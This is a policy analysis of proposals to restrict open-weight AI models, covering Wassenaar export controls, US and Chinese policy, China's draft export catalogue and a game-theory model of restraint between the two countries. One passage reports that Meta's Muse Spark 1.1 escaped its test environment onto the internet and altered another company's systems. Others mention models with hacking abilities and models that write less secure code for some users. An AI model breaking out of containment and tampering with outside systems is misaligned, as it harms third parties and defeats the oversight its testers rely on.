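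*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anyone could implement it, and how it would affect digital sovereignty, a country's control over its own technology. A government can enforce a ban on publication against domestic companies because they have offices and bank accounts it can reach. It cannot realistically find every private copy, so a ban on possession would mostly affect people who obey the law.

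The sovereignty problem arises when other governments build on the banned model. Lawfare reports that two days after the June order, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Qwen. If an American ban forced Hugging Face to remove a model like Qwen, the removal could disrupt public services in countries that had no say in the decision. This is one argument for deciding on bans internationally, or at least for giving existing users time to switch models.

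### The Wassenaar Arrangement

Governments already coordinate some export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996 and covers conventional weapons and goods with both civilian and military uses ("dual-use" goods). Its 42 members include the United States, Russia, India, Japan, South Korea and most of the European Union (Wassenaar Arrangement, *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes*, 2025), but not China.

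Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree by consensus on lists of items to control. Each country then puts the lists into its own law and decides which exports to license. Global Affairs Canada, for example, repeats some of the Wassenaar text word for word in its national list. Members also exchange information about sales and risks. According to a WTO document, their decisions are politically binding and each state applies them at its own discretion. The arrangement has no inspections like the IAEA's, so it relies on members to police their own companies.

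The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) has the same gap as American law because it exempts all software and technology "in the public domain". A separate exemption for software on general sale excludes encryption products, but the public-domain exemption does not. Privacy International's *Open-source software* reports that some governments have tried to control free encryption software anyway. Members can therefore be stricter than the lists require, but the lists do not oblige them to control published weights.

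To cover open-weight models, the members would have to make several changes:

- add an entry for model weights, with a capability or compute threshold
- exclude those weights from the public-domain exemption
- agree that posting weights publicly counts as an export to every country
- agree on tests, and on a rule against approving a release that another member has refused

The first two are small changes to the text. The third would turn an export licence into a release approval. The fourth would limit the national discretion that makes the arrangement easy to join, but without that limit a developer could seek approval from the most lenient member, as it could under mutual recognition.

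All 42 members would have to agree, including Russia. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that a Russian veto stopped several additions to the lists. The changes the chair announced for 2025 covered items such as lasers, cameras, parachutes and ceramic composites, and none concerned AI models. The members hold only one plenary meeting a year, and WorldECR (2024) cites an analysis that attributes long delays to this and the unanimity rule. A proposal that failed in December 2026 might have to wait until December 2027. Open-weight models would probably match today's best closed ones at hacking before then, since AISI estimated that they lag by four to seven months in cyber capabilities.

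China could join only if every member agreed. Russia has blocked even Montenegro, which says it meets all the conditions, according to The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025). Russia might be friendlier to China, but the United States or one of its allies could object.

Some members have responded to the deadlock by adopting controls together outside the arrangement. SIPRI reports that a growing number of states, and the European Union, now control items that Russia kept off the lists. The United States and its allies could do the same for model weights. Their controls would bind Amazon, Meta and Mistral, but not Moonshot, Zhipu, DeepSeek or Alibaba, which produce most of the strongest open-weight models. Only China can require those four companies to seek permission before they publish, and Uren reported in July that China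 was considering export restrictions on open-weight models.

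## How the United States and China use open-weight releases

A treaty on releasing weights would require the American and Chinese governments to give up something both find useful. When businesses, universities and public services abroad build on a country's models, that country can gain customers and influence, and its rival can lose income. Both governments have therefore mostly let their companies publish weights, although each has started to worry about how the other benefits.

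### What a country gains when foreigners adopt its models

The most visible effect of open-weight releases is lower prices. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any company with servers can sell access to it. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that competition among these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of the computing. In *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Tao (2026) reports that in autumn 2026 DeepSeek charged $3.96 for a million tokens of output from V4 Pro, while Anthropic charged $20 for the same amount from Claude Opus 5.5 (a token is a short piece of text, often a word). Opus is the stronger model, so the comparison exaggerates the saving on hard tasks. But for routine work, an American developer has to compete with a product at a fifth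 of its price, and it cannot spend any income it loses on its next model.

Sales of cloud services and chips are harder for the exporting country to capture. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, suggests that people who build on Alibaba's Qwen models might send more business to Chinese cloud companies. Some of that business goes to American companies. Amazon started selling access to Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in October 2026, according to Tao, and Microsoft already offered DeepSeek's R1. According to Brookings, Hugging Face investigated its break-in with a version of GLM-5.2 that Nvidia had compressed to run faster. Chinese chips are also less attractive to foreign users so far, so a popular Chinese model probably helps Nvidia more than Huawei. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* reports that people in the Chinese industry put Huawei's AI chips about two generations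 behind the leading ones, and that Chinese developers still train their best models largely on foreign hardware that they reach through partners abroad.

China's chip shortage is itself a reason to publish, because other companies can then serve the customers.

A widely used family of models can also become a standard without any standards body choosing it. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a feedback loop in which adoption leads to improvements, which lead to more adoption. A hospital that has fine-tuned Qwen for its own records and trained its staff to use it will find switching expensive. This gives the next Qwen model an advantage with that hospital even if a competitor's model is slightly better.

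Releasing a model's weights gives a country some influence over what the model produces abroad. Webster notes that Chinese developers build some political discipline into the weights, so a foreign company that downloads a model gets that discipline too unless it retrains the model. The Manhattan Institute's brief adds that several Chinese models write less secure code for some users, depending on who they appear to be. But a government has much less control over a published model than over an online service.

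Many customers want open weights because foreign users are most attracted to the models that a government can least easily use as leverage against them. When the American government's June 2026 order led Anthropic to switch off its two best models, an analyst at Counterpoint Research told Fortune (2026) that it was "a great move for China".

### How widely foreigners use Chinese models

The available figures show very large growth but do not measure foreign adoption well. By March 2026, according to Luong, developers had made more than 100,000 models from the Qwen family, the most of any family on Hugging Face. Just Security reported a later count of more than 200,000, which may reflect growth or a different counting method. Both counts include abandoned experiments as well as products with millions of users.

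Chinese models processed about 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, compared with around 100 billion at the start of 2024. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, takes the figure from the head of China's National Data Administration. It covers Chinese models in general, so it is little help in estimating how many people outside China run open weights. Neither figure shows what share of AI use in other countries depends on Chinese weights, which a negotiator would want to know.

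Chinese models also appear to have reached American developers. Tao cites a Bloomberg report from December 2025 that Meta used Qwen, among other models, to train its own system.

The strategy has not made much money yet. BOFIT describes profits in China's AI industry as weak, because publishing models largely relies on income that may come later. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*, reports that Chinese developers kept competing aggressively on price even as their models grew. A restriction on publishing would therefore reduce China's influence abroad but might not reduce the developers' profits much in the short run.

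### American policy from 2024 to 2026

In July 2024 the NTIA, the American agency that had warned about unrestricted foreign weights, found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at home. But it recommended that the government keep collecting evidence about what the models could do and prepare to act if the risks grew.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 moved official policy from monitoring open weights for danger, the position a year earlier, to promoting them as part of a competition with China. It said open models had geostrategic value because they could become global standards in some areas of business and research. The plan proposed to help start-ups and academics get computing power, and left developers to decide whether to release their models. It also directed CAISI, the government's testing centre, to check Chinese models for censorship and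 Communist Party talking points.

The voluntary review of frontier models that the White House completed in August 2026 could have reversed this, but it apparently excludes all open-weight models, including Chinese ones, according to Mark MacCarthy in Tech Policy Press. He attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign led by Nvidia and a new lobby group, the Little Tech Association. The campaigners wanted to stop export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, which some officials had suggested in retaliation for distillation. In MacCarthy's view, they overshot that goal by also helping to exempt open models from the safety review.

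The exemption would have an odd result for Meta's Muse Spark models. During a cybersecurity test, the closed version 1.1 got onto the internet through a mistake in the test setup and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. Under the exemption, version 1.2 would get less official scrutiny than version 1.1, even though Meta could switch off 1.1 but could never recall 1.2 once its weights were public.

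Supporters of the exemption can reply that reviewing safeguards is pointless when any user can remove them. MacCarthy answers that people can strip safeguards from closed models too. This is true but does not help much, because the developer of a closed model can usually notice and respond. A better answer is that the review could test what the weights can do without safeguards, as Tse and colleagues recommend.

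MacCarthy also thinks the exemption weakens the American position abroad. If every model had to pass a safety review before sale in the United States, Chinese developers would have a commercial reason to accept common rules.

### The technology companies' letter

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is the main statement of the industry's case. It is dated 24 July, eight days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 online and shortly before Moonshot released the model's weights. About 270 companies and organisations signed it.

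They argue that businesses should be able to choose a cheap, specialised model for everyday work and pay for a frontier model only when they need one. They also argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, since a closed model can be breached or go wrong in ways outsiders cannot detect. They ask the government to provide computing power for start-ups and researchers, to provide shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

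Most of the signatories would gain commercially from more open models:

| Signatories | How they benefit |
|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD and Intel | Sell chips to anyone who runs a model, whoever trained it |
| Amazon, Microsoft and CoreWeave | Rent out the machines and can host models without paying to train them |
| Meta and Mistral | Publish weights and would bear the cost of a restriction |
| Uber, DoorDash and Siemens | Buy AI services and want lower prices |
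| Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator | Invest in start-ups, many of which build on open models |

OpenAI and Google also signed, although they keep their best models closed. They gave up little by signing, since the letter does not commit anyone to publish anything. Anthropic, which would face more competition from strong open models, did not sign. A government should be careful about treating a long list of signatures as independent advice on safety, although these interests do not make either side's arguments wrong.

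The letter's signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", and their use of the word "premature" implies that some later restriction might be justified. However, they do not propose a level of danger at which a developer should stop publishing weights, and a treaty would have to set one.

### Chinese models in American government

In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek products and services from their systems and stop buying them. Tao describes an Energy Department notice of 27 October that lists supply-chain and data-security risks among the reasons.

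The United States has restricted DeepSeek's products in government offices but left businesses free to use Chinese weights. The concern about data applies mainly to DeepSeek's online service, not to weights that an agency runs on its own machines, though hidden flaws in the model could still matter.

A wider ban could backfire. A Brookings commentary compares it to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which kept the cars out of the United States but, by its account, raised prices for Americans and sped up Chinese dominance of other markets. The commentary recommends building better American open models instead.

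The Manhattan Institute's brief proposes that leading American laboratories publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after each has passed an independent risk evaluation. In return, they would get the exemption from antitrust law that they want so that they can cooperate against the theft and distillation of their models. The laboratories now often keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation.

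This would give the United States a form of approval before publication, which the current review does not provide. But each scheduled release would also raise the capability limit in any treaty that exempts models no stronger than the best public one.

### Openness and control in Chinese policy

Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 with a speech that both sides of the debate could quote. He called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". He also called for greater awareness of risk and for AI that stays secure and controllable, and ended by warning about loss of control.

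Webster thinks foreign commentators paid too much attention to the line about openness. The phrase "open source and openness" goes back to a 2017 national AI plan, before large language models existed, and Chinese leaders have long paired development with security. He reads the speech as evidence that the government wants both and has not yet decided how to balance them.

Chinese officials were already discussing tighter limits. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* reports that closed-door talks led by the commerce ministry began in June and covered both open and closed models. The options ranged from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) says the talks involved companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, and extended to unreleased models.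 Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026) relays a Financial Times report of 21 July that the ministry was also consulting chip companies. Yet Chinese laboratory leaders at the Shanghai conference told the Asia Society's visitors that they had felt no government pressure to close their models. They may not have known about the talks, or may have preferred not to discuss them.

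Webster infers from the steady flow of releases that Chinese officials did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as unacceptable risks, since the government could have stopped the companies from publishing them. He doubts that fear of dissidents would lead it to restrict releases, because anyone who used a downloaded model to organise opposition would still have to reach people over Chinese platforms, which check users' identities and monitor their posts. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more likely reason for a clampdown.

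He was writing in August, when Chinese models still scored well behind the best American ones in official tests of hacking ability. GLM-5.3 has since narrowed that gap. AsiaOne's report adds that Claude Mythos Preview had already alarmed Beijing about AI-assisted attacks and led Chinese companies to try to build equivalents.

### The draft export catalogue

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. In Announcement No. 48 of 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, of which 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The public could comment until 15 November.

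The draft bans 14 exports and restricts 26 across all three fields. Rong (2026) sets out many of the AI thresholds in an analysis of the "AI ban" for the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang. The table combines these thresholds with the two cyber entries that the ministry gave as examples.

| Area | Banned exports | Exports that need a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on China's "core data" | Models trained on "important data", or core technology for models that used at least 10²⁶ operations in training, have at least 2 trillion weights, or rank in the world's top ten |
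| Agents | High-performance agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Agents above set scores, for example in coordinating 60 agents at once or choosing among 200 tools |
| Chips | None | Advanced designs, such as those for 14-nanometre or finer manufacturing |
| Computing clusters | None | Technology for clusters of 10,000 or more AI chips |
| Cyber tools | AI that generates and mutates malicious code | AI that helps to find software vulnerabilities |

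"Core data" and "important data" are categories in Chinese law for information relevant to national security, and core data is the more sensitive of the two. The compute threshold for models is ten times the European Union's and equals the one in the abandoned American AI Diffusion Rule. Rong counts three models already above the size threshold of 2 trillion weights: Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. But a developer could stay below that threshold by training a smaller model for longer. The top-ten rule is harder to avoid, although it depends on whose ranking the ministry uses and would cover less capable models if foreign developers fell behind.

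China's rules depend more on how a model leaves the country than on what it can do. The ministry's spokesperson told reporters, in answers Xinhua published, that the test is whether restricted technology itself moves abroad. *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, describes this as the difference between providing a service and transferring a technology. The table applies the spokesperson's answers to a model above one of the restricted thresholds.

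| How the model reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an app, a website or a programming interface | Outside the controls |
| As a light version on the user's own device | Outside the controls |
| As weights that the developer has already published | Outside the controls |
| As weights that the developer publishes in future | Automatic licence |
| On the developer's own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence possible |
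| On a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |

The spokesperson said that under an automatic licence, companies could in effect export as soon as they filed the paperwork. Caixin (2026), a Chinese business news outlet, likewise reported that future open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences and that earlier ones would stay outside the licensing system.

Rong applies this to existing models. Kimi K3 and the open version of Qwen3.8-Max are above the size threshold but would not need a licence because their weights are public. DeepSeek V4-Pro is below the threshold, at 1.6 trillion parameters, and ranks in the top ten, but would be exempt for the same reason. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so Baidu would need a licence to install it on a foreign customer's servers.

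The Chinese system would therefore be stricter about a sale to one known company than about a release to everybody. American export law has the same gap. Unlike an American developer, a Chinese developer would have to file before publishing, so the government would know in advance and could later make the licence harder to get.

Part of the system took effect at once. From 16 October until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register before they export any listed technology, whether by selling it, licensing it for use abroad or letting a foreign owner take control of it. They must state who is exporting the technology, who will receive it, where it is going, its purpose and its value. This form suits a contract with a named buyer better than a public release, which is open to anyone and usually free. Companies decide for themselves whether they have to register, according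 to the fuller version of the spokesperson's answers on the Chinese news site ifeng.

At least two developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, seem to have registered quickly. On 22 October a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster reported that they had completed the process and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". The companies had not confirmed the report (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). The report's wording makes registration sound like permission, although the announcement only requires companies to submit information. If the report is right, officials already expect developers to come to them before an open release.

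### Restraint or national advantage

Parts of the draft seem to be a step towards restraint. The spokesperson warned that tools for generating malicious code could reach non-state or malicious actors and threaten "the common security of humanity", and said the controls should keep AI under human control. A Chinese researcher quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) called the AI entries a new way to prevent proliferation. The ban on exporting malicious-code technology comes closest to a red line. Its effect on open weights depends on whether regulators apply it only to specialised hacking tools or also to general models that can do the same work.

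Much of the rest of the catalogue looks designed to protect Chinese industry. It includes solar-cell manufacturing and chip designs, which are not useful for writing computer viruses. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade professor, told Global Times that the catalogue could stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" advanced technology.

Rong connects the draft to Manus, a start-up that built a popular AI agent in China and then moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025 for at least $2 billion. Chinese authorities forbade the deal in April 2026, and in August Manus announced that it was independent again. The new registration duty covers this kind of change of ownership. Rong calls the policy "technology sovereignty" and expects the list to give China a bargaining chip in talks on AI governance.

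The most plausible explanation for China's treatment of open weights is that it uses the weights to win users and protects the methods behind them. People who download a model learn little about the training data and techniques that produced it, whereas the buyer of a company like Manus also gets the engineers. The spokesperson also promised easier exports to members of WAICO, the cooperation organisation that China sponsors, which suggests that the government values wide adoption. Neither concern about misuse nor concern about losing its lead fully explains the policy. A government mainly worried about misuse would be stricter about publishing a model than about selling it to one customer, because it can investigate a customer. A government mainly worried about losing its lead would be unlikely to let rivals download its best models for free.

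The draft could become more restrictive with few new procedures. Catherine Thorbecke writes in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is not shutting off the supply of open models but is making clear that it can. The ministry would have to require a test of dangerous abilities, and refuse or delay models that did badly, to turn the automatic licence into a safety control. The two registrations completed within a week of the announcement are not evidence that officials examined either developer's models for danger. A refusal on safety grounds, especially of a model that would have sold well abroad, would be much better evidence that China was moving towards restraint.

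## Whether the United States and China could accept a common rule

The American and Chinese leaders met three times in 2026. They agreed to keep discussing AI and to warn each other about incidents, but they set no limit on publishing model weights. A narrow rule might still suit both countries, since attackers could use a dangerous open-weight model against either. The rule would last only if each government gained more by keeping it than by breaking it.

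### What the two governments agreed in 2026

| Meeting | Result on AI | Mention of open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | American plan for a joint safety protocol | Only by implication |
| Chengdu, July | Asia-Pacific statement in favour of open-source AI with "strong security assurance" | Yes, but no rule on release |
| Washington, September | An AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents | No |
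| Shenzhen, November | General support for human control of AI | No |

The talks in Beijing produced few major new deals, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026). But NOTUS reported that Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, told CNBC that the United States and China would set up a protocol on AI safety, including who gets to use the technology. Such a protocol would eventually have to deal with open releases of model weights, because nobody can control who uses them.

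The July statement came from ministers of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), whose 21 members include both countries. The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026) quotes an analyst who thinks "strong security assurance" lets hesitant governments test open models before adopting them. The statement did not stop Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3's weights later that month.

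The September summit produced the most concrete result. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the official Chinese list, whose seventh item sets up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, gives the American wording alongside it. The White House promised the next exchange "by" November, and China "in" November. The White House also called the subject "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. Neither passage mentions open weights or defines an incident.

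The dialogue grew out of trade negotiations. Officials held the first session during trade talks shortly before the summit, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This origin gives the dialogue experienced negotiators but also ties it to a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would not oblige either government to use the methods, or to hold back a model that did badly in the tests.

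Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese government's readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's "safety risks" and for AI to stay under human control. A slightly different version on Guangming Online has "security risks", because the same Chinese word can mean safety or security. A treaty would have to be clearer, since Americans often use "safety" for accidents and "security" for attacks.

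Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese readout contains only the general statement about human control. Trump told NBC that both leaders wanted some minimum guardrails but had not discussed what the minimum would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

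The readout does not mention open weights or a session of the AI dialogue, and it is unclear whether the November exchange took place separately. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship, but that China's foreign ministry gave no details or timeline. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

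### A two-state example

The numbers in this example are invented. Each month, the United States and China each choose whether to publish or withhold models that would be useful to attackers. A state that publishes alone gains 6 points from foreign users, while two states that both publish gain 3 each. A state that withholds while the other publishes loses 1 point as customers leave. If either state publishes, each also loses 4 points because attackers everywhere get the model. The table shows the American result first in each cell.

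| | China withholds | China publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **United States withholds** | 0, 0 | −5, 2 |
| **United States publishes** | 2, −5 | −1, −1 |

The United States and China do better if both withhold the weights (0 each) than if both publish them (−1 each). But in any single month, each state does better by publishing, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a promise that covered only one month would fail.

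Restraint can last if a breach brings a response. Suppose both countries expect the rule to stay useful for another twelve months, and China would need one month to establish a US breach and two more to publish a comparable model. If the United States breaks the rule, it gains 2 points a month for three months and loses 1 point a month for the remaining nine, for a total of −3. It would score 0 by complying, so it does better by complying.

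More generally, if the response takes D months and the rule stays useful for T months, cheating fails to pay when

$$2D-(T-D)<0,\quad\text{or}\quad D<\frac{T}{3}$$

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Case | D | T | Total from cheating | Does restraint hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3 | 12 | −3 | Yes |
| Shorter lag between the two countries | 2 | 12 | −6 | Yes |
| Three months to establish a breach | 5 | 12 | +3 | No |
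| Shorter lag for a developer in a third country | 3 | 6 | +3 | No |
| China relies more on open releases | 3 | 12 | +21 for China | No |

A shorter lag can therefore make cheating either less or more attractive. If Chinese developers are close behind American ones, China can respond quickly to a breach, which discourages cheating. But if developers in other countries are close behind too, one of them will soon publish an equivalent model, so the two governments have less to lose by breaking the rule first.

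Slow detection makes cheating worthwhile because the cheater keeps its advantage for longer. Most of the delay would come from arguments about who published the model and whether the rule covered it, not from finding it. In the slow case, compliance would again be the better choice if penalties such as sanctions or lost market access took more than 3 points from the cheater.

If both governments knew that the rule would end for good after twelve months, cheating would become worthwhile once fewer than nine months remained, and each would have a reason to cheat first. They should renew the rule long before it expires.

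In the last case, China gains 8 points by publishing alone and 5 when both publish, perhaps because its companies have too few chips to serve foreign customers themselves. Net of the harm, China gets 1 point a month when both publish and 0 when both withhold. Fast detection cannot help, because China prefers having no rule.

The United States could offer China a concession in return for restraint, such as access to a closed model for Chinese defenders. If the concession continued until the United States responded to a breach, it would have to be worth more than 2.33 points a month to China. It would also have to lower the United States' payoff by less than 0.33 points a month, or the United States would gain by cheating. The concession would therefore have to help China more than seven times as much as it hurt the United States, and few concessions do.

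A narrower rule works better. If it covers only models whose release would harm each state by 8 points a month instead of 4, China gains nothing by publishing alone and loses 3 points a month once the United States responds. The United States loses 2 points a month even if it publishes alone. Both states then have reason to hold back without a concession. This is a good reason to start with the most dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, and to leave out ordinary open-weight models.

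The example assumes that both governments see the harm, but Webster's reading of China's steady releases casts doubt on this. If Chinese officials put the harm below 3 points, China would prefer to let both countries publish, even in the starting case.

### Objections from the two governments

Each government would worry that the other's inspectors were spies. A rule on release needs fewer inspections than a rule on training, because anyone can download a published model and test it. Each country could test its own models before release, and the other could check the results on the published model. However, the other country would discover a careless or dishonest test only after publication. Inspections before release would catch more, and the governments could add them later for the few models near the threshold.

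Theft is a related fear. An American company will not want to give Chinese officials access to its weights, and the United States has already accused Moonshot of copying American models through distillation. Theft matters mainly for models that a government refuses to release, since developers plan to publish the others anyway. For refused models, the two sides could limit their exchange to a score and a hash of the file. Each government should keep detailed results on hacking or biology to itself, because they could help the other side's military.

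A ban would also affect the two countries unequally. The best American models are already closed, so their developers would give up little and would face less competition from free models. Chinese developers would lose their main way of reaching foreign users. China could fairly ask for something in return, but chips would be difficult to offer. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence, and that China had ordered few of them, according to AsiaOne. More H200s may therefore be worth little to China. A new American rule that took effect on the day of the summit further restricted its access to better chips.

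Giving defenders access to closed models looks more promising. Chinese hospitals and power companies could use an American model through a monitored service to find flaws in their own software. The United States would risk the Chinese government using the service to find flaws in other people's software, but it could watch for that and cut off access. China would have to trust a service that an American order could shut down overnight, as one did in June, so a fixed period of guaranteed access would help.

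The hardest objection may be that the leading country wants to stay ahead. Trump told reporters in September that "Whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the outlet that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but the value they place on AI in their competition makes strong joint action very difficult. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a precautionary slowdown, he also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead.

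These worries apply much more to a pause in development than to a rule on publication. Under a release rule, American companies could keep improving and selling closed models, so the American lead would probably last at least as long. Bessent calls that lead the best defence against attackers using dangerous Chinese models. The lead helps if defenders get the stronger American models early, but attackers can still use models that are already published. China has more reason to object to a release rule, because it could help preserve the American lead. Limiting the rule to a few dangerous abilities, with regular reviews by both countries, would answer part of that objection.

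### American law

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, so 34 of the 100 senators can block one. The Senate still approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, by 74 votes to 26, although it rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests two years later. China has no comparable requirement, and ratified WAICO's founding agreement in less than four months.

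The president can avoid the two-thirds vote. Congress can approve an international agreement by ordinary legislation, which needs a majority in both houses and usually 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. The president can also make a political commitment without a vote, as Barack Obama did with the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. But China would know that a later president can leave such a commitment just as easily, as Trump did in 2018.

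None of these routes avoids the need for a domestic law. A political commitment by the president cannot make it illegal for Meta to publish model weights, and a treaty usually needs legislation before it binds private companies. Congress passed a law in 1998, for example, to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention. An administration that cannot get a release law through Congress therefore cannot keep its promise to China. If it can, it may not need a treaty, because the law could be written to take effect only when China adopts an equivalent one.

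Even a treaty approved by the Senate would also have to comply with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that require official permission to publish. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that export licences for encryption source code were an unlawful prior restraint, though it later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case. Another appeals court held in 2000 that source code was protected speech. Developers would argue that weights deserve the same protection.

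The government could reply that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, while nobody learns anything by reading trillions of weights. Courts might not accept that distinction, so a licensing law would still need the speech protections that Vagle recommends. The Supreme Court provided a model in 1965, when it allowed film licensing only if the censor decided quickly, bore the burden of proof and had to defend a refusal promptly in court.

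Those conditions affect the choice between the three arrangements. An international agency that took 90 days to decide, and whose refusals no American judge could review, would be hard to defend in court. An American regulator that applied an agreed test to a few dangerous abilities, decided within weeks and had to justify each refusal to a judge would have a much better chance. But a court might still strike down the American rule while the Chinese one stayed in force, and China would probably insist on a clause letting it suspend its own rule if that happened.

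### Steps short of a treaty

Four smaller steps would need less trust than a treaty.

| Step | What each government must do | What it reveals to the other | New American law? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | Staff a contact point and define an incident | Thefts, accidents and attacks | No | Channel agreed in September |
| Shared tests | Agree on tasks, settings and scoring | How it tests for dangerous abilities | No, if developers volunteer | Exchange of methods expected |
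| Notice before release | Collect developers' plans and pass them on | Coming releases | Probably, if notice is compulsory | No agreement |
| Parallel national rules | Forbid publication above the same threshold | Results for models near the threshold | Yes | No agreement |

Incident alerts require the least from either side. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. For open weights, the definition of an incident should include the theft of a withheld model and the discovery of a dangerous new ability in a public one. For instance, an alert about GLM-5.3's attack on Firefox could have gone to Chinese network operators as soon as American researchers confirmed it. Such an alert comes too late to stop the weights being copied, but defenders can still act on it. Governments may be slow to admit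 a theft to a rival, so a short warning should be enough, without an explanation of how the theft happened.

Shared tests would give both governments a common way to describe danger. They would have to agree on test settings as well as questions, as the gap between the American and British reading scores showed. They could practise on already public models without exposing any secrets. But the White House would have to show China the kind of test measures it has not made public at home.

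Notice before release would do more to protect people. Thirty days' warning of a strong open-weight model would let both countries test it and start patching. China is better placed to provide such notice because of its new export registration. The US review apparently leaves out open-weight models, so Washington might know less about Meta's next release than Beijing knows about Zhipu's. Companies could give notice voluntarily at first. They might hesitate to reveal launch dates to foreign competitors, but the notice could go only to the testing institutes.

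Under parallel national rules, each country would pass its own law with the same threshold, and neither would answer to an international body. The nuclear cuts of 1991 are a precedent. That autumn George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from deployment, and Mikhail Gorbachev made similar promises for the Soviet Union about a week later. Both countries made large cuts without a treaty, although neither could fully verify the other's. Compliance with a rule against publishing weights would be easier to check, because any breach would be public.

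Matching national laws would also fit what the two governments have said better than an agency would. Trump opposes global regulation, but a national law would leave the decision to the United States. He would still have to overcome his reluctance to add guardrails at home, which he expressed at the September summit. China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, with US-China dialogue alongside it, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). After the United States signed an AI declaration with nine other countries in November, China's foreign ministry objected to closed and exclusive groups, Yicai reported. China might accept matching laws more readily if other countries could adopt the same rule and help revise it.

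Either government could repeal its law, but that usually takes time and happens in public, so the other would have some warning. Each law could also include a clause that automatically suspends it if the other country allows a forbidden release. Both governments would then know the response in advance and wouldn't need to negotiate it during a crisis.

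## What developing countries stand to gain and lose

A release rule agreed between the United States and China would affect what people in every other country can download. Most of those countries have no developer near the frontier. The poorer ones use open weights for work they could not otherwise afford, but many would struggle to defend themselves against an attacker using the same models.

### Why poorer countries use open weights

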